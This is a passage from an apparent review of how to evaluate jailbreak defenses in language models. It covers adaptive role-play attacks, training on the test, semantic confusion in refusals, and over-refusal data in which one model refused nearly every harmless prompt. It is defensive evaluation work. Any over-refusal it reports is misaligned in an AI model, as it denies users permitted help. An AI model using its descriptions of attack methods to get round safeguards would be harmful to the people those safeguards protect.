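On Qwen3-4B, the adaptive attack revealed a difference between training on fixed answers and on-policy training, but the fixed jailbreaks did not. On gpt-oss-20b, both kinds of training led to perfect scores against the adaptive attack, although training on fixed answers had nearly destroyed the model's ability to do math. On-policy training avoided that collapse, but it still lowered Qwen3-8B's math score by more than 21 points, which is hard to reconcile with the "minimal" degradation in the paper's title.

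This design shows that on-policy training did more than teach the models to refuse 100 particular requests, because they also refused new ones, even when an attacker kept rewriting the role play. The design can't show how the models would respond to ciphers, gradient attacks or other formats absent from training. The attacker could have moved away from role play, but it started from examples in the same training pool, so it was probably a weak test of other formats.

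The jailbreak tests also had no harmless role-play requests, so a model that refused all role play would have done just as well. Han and colleagues did test for over-refusal in a separate experiment on safety warnings, but that experiment doesn't show what the jailbreak training did.

### Training on the test

Once a model has been trained on a rewriting style, its results on that style no longer indicate how it will behave on new ones. Suppose a model answers 40% of harmful requests in each of ten styles. Training it on two of them brings their rates to zero but leaves the other eight unchanged. The measured rate would be 0% on the two trained styles, 32% on all ten, and 40% on the other eight. Only the test on those eight shows that the fix did nothing for unfamiliar styles.

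Testing with new requests doesn't solve this if they are worded in the same style as the training requests. After fine-tuning on past-tense requests, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused new past-tense requests, but that result alone doesn't show how it would respond to other kinds of rewording. Nasr and colleagues think defenses often fail because developers build them around small collections of known attacks, while real attackers use different ones.

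The remedy is to leave whole styles or attack types out of training. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defense that adjusts selected attention heads, which are components of a language model. When the researchers trained it only on plain harmful requests, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. When they added two kinds of jailbreak to the training, it rejected 96.6%, with about the same over-refusal. The high rejection rate therefore didn't depend on training with those jailbreaks.

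Even a style that the developer left out of training can resemble one in the training data. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* designed its wrappers independently of SORRY-Bench, but in two of the seven, the user claims a professional reason for asking, which is close to misrepresentation. That may be one reason WIFA-Boost helped Qwen more against misrepresentation than against logical appeals.

A developer can also train on the test indirectly. If they try 20 versions of a fix and keep the one with the best score on the unseen styles, that score will probably be too optimistic. They need another set of styles that they use only once, after choosing the final version.

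### When a fix makes refusals less consistent

A fix can also make a model answer one wording of a harmless question and refuse another. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) call this semantic confusion. They collected 2,000 harmless prompts that sound somewhat risky and generated five paraphrases of each. For each prompt a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts it had accepted.

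They then gave each refused prompt a confusion score, based on how differently the model processed it and its accepted neighbors. The score combines differences in the model's representations of the words, the probabilities it assigns to them, and how well it predicts each prompt as a whole. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts that score at least 0.75.

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the harmless prompts, but the confusion rate was 40.9% for Mistral and 0.4% for Qwen. The over-refusal rate alone would not have shown this difference.

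But the size of the gap depends heavily on the cutoff. The average confusion scores were 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, and scores within each model varied little, so a cutoff of 0.75 turned a modest difference in averages into a very large gap. The accepted neighbors may also not be true paraphrases. Anonto and colleagues kept any paraphrase with an embedding similarity of at least 0.60, a threshold that failed to exclude any of the 56 meaning-breaking edits in Frias's audit. A more direct measure would be the disagreement within each family of harmless paraphrases, after checking that they mean the same thing.

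Anonto and colleagues suggest using confusion to judge jailbreak defenses but don't test any. Experiments by Xue and colleagues suggest how a defense could increase confusion. Harmful training requests also contain harmless words, such as a polite opening or the name of an everyday object. If those words are always followed by a refusal in training, the model may learn to refuse when they appear elsewhere.

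To test this, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from training requests and keep the rest. It then rephrased the harmless versions in three steps, moving further from the original wording each time. These are the shares that the uncensored Llama 3 refused:

| Harmless version | Before training | Trained with ordinary requests mixed in | Trained on refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
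| Closest to the harmful request | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100.0% |
| First rephrasing | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100.0% |
| Second rephrasing | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Third rephrasing | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

The model trained only on refusals was consistent because it refused almost everything. With ordinary requests mixed in, refusals depended much more on the wording. The third rephrasing drops some details, so it isn't a strict paraphrase, but all four versions are harmless.

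Suppose a model originally answers all five paraphrases of a harmless question, so the disagreement within that family is zero. After a fix, the attack success rate on harmful requests drops from 30% to 5%, but the model now refuses two of the five harmless paraphrases. The chance that two different paraphrases get different decisions rises to 2 × 2 × 3 / (5 × 4), or 60%, so the fix has also made the model less predictable for ordinary users.

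Xue and colleagues reduced the problem by replacing the 22,000 ordinary instructions in the training data with 248 of the harmless versions, paired with helpful answers. Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell from 99.9% to 59.2%, and refusals of math problems fell from 95.8% to 1.0%. SORRY-Bench attack success rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, still far below the original 85.7%.

### Reading the two rates together

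Suppose a model answers 20% of unseen paraphrases of harmful requests, with one attempt at each. An adaptive attack gets a harmful answer to 90% of the same requests within 100 attempts. A developer tries four fixes:

| | Paraphrase rate | Adaptive success | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix 1 | 2% (low) | 5% (low) | The fix works on ordinary rewording and withstood this attack at this budget. |
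| Fix 2 | 2% (low) | 85% (high) | A single rewording rarely works, but a persistent attacker can still get most answers. |
| Fix 3 | 18% (high) | 5% (low) | The attack was probably too weak, or the two tests judged different things. |
| Fix 4 | 18% (high) | 85% (high) | The fix made little difference to either kind of user. |

Fix 3 should make the developer suspicious. An attacker could send one random paraphrase of each request and expect to succeed on about 18% of the requests, so a competent adaptive attack should do at least that well. The attack may have had a bug or started from poor prompts. Some paraphrases may also have become milder than the base requests, or the judge may have been stricter about answers to the attack.

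Fix 2 could still be worth keeping if most harmful answers go to people who ask once and give up, but the developer shouldn't present it as protection against determined attackers.

Fix 1 has the best scores, but the developer still needs to check that the model remains useful. After gpt-oss-20b was trained on fixed answers, jailbreaks had a success rate of zero on both of Han and colleagues' tests, but the model solved at most 7% of the math problems.
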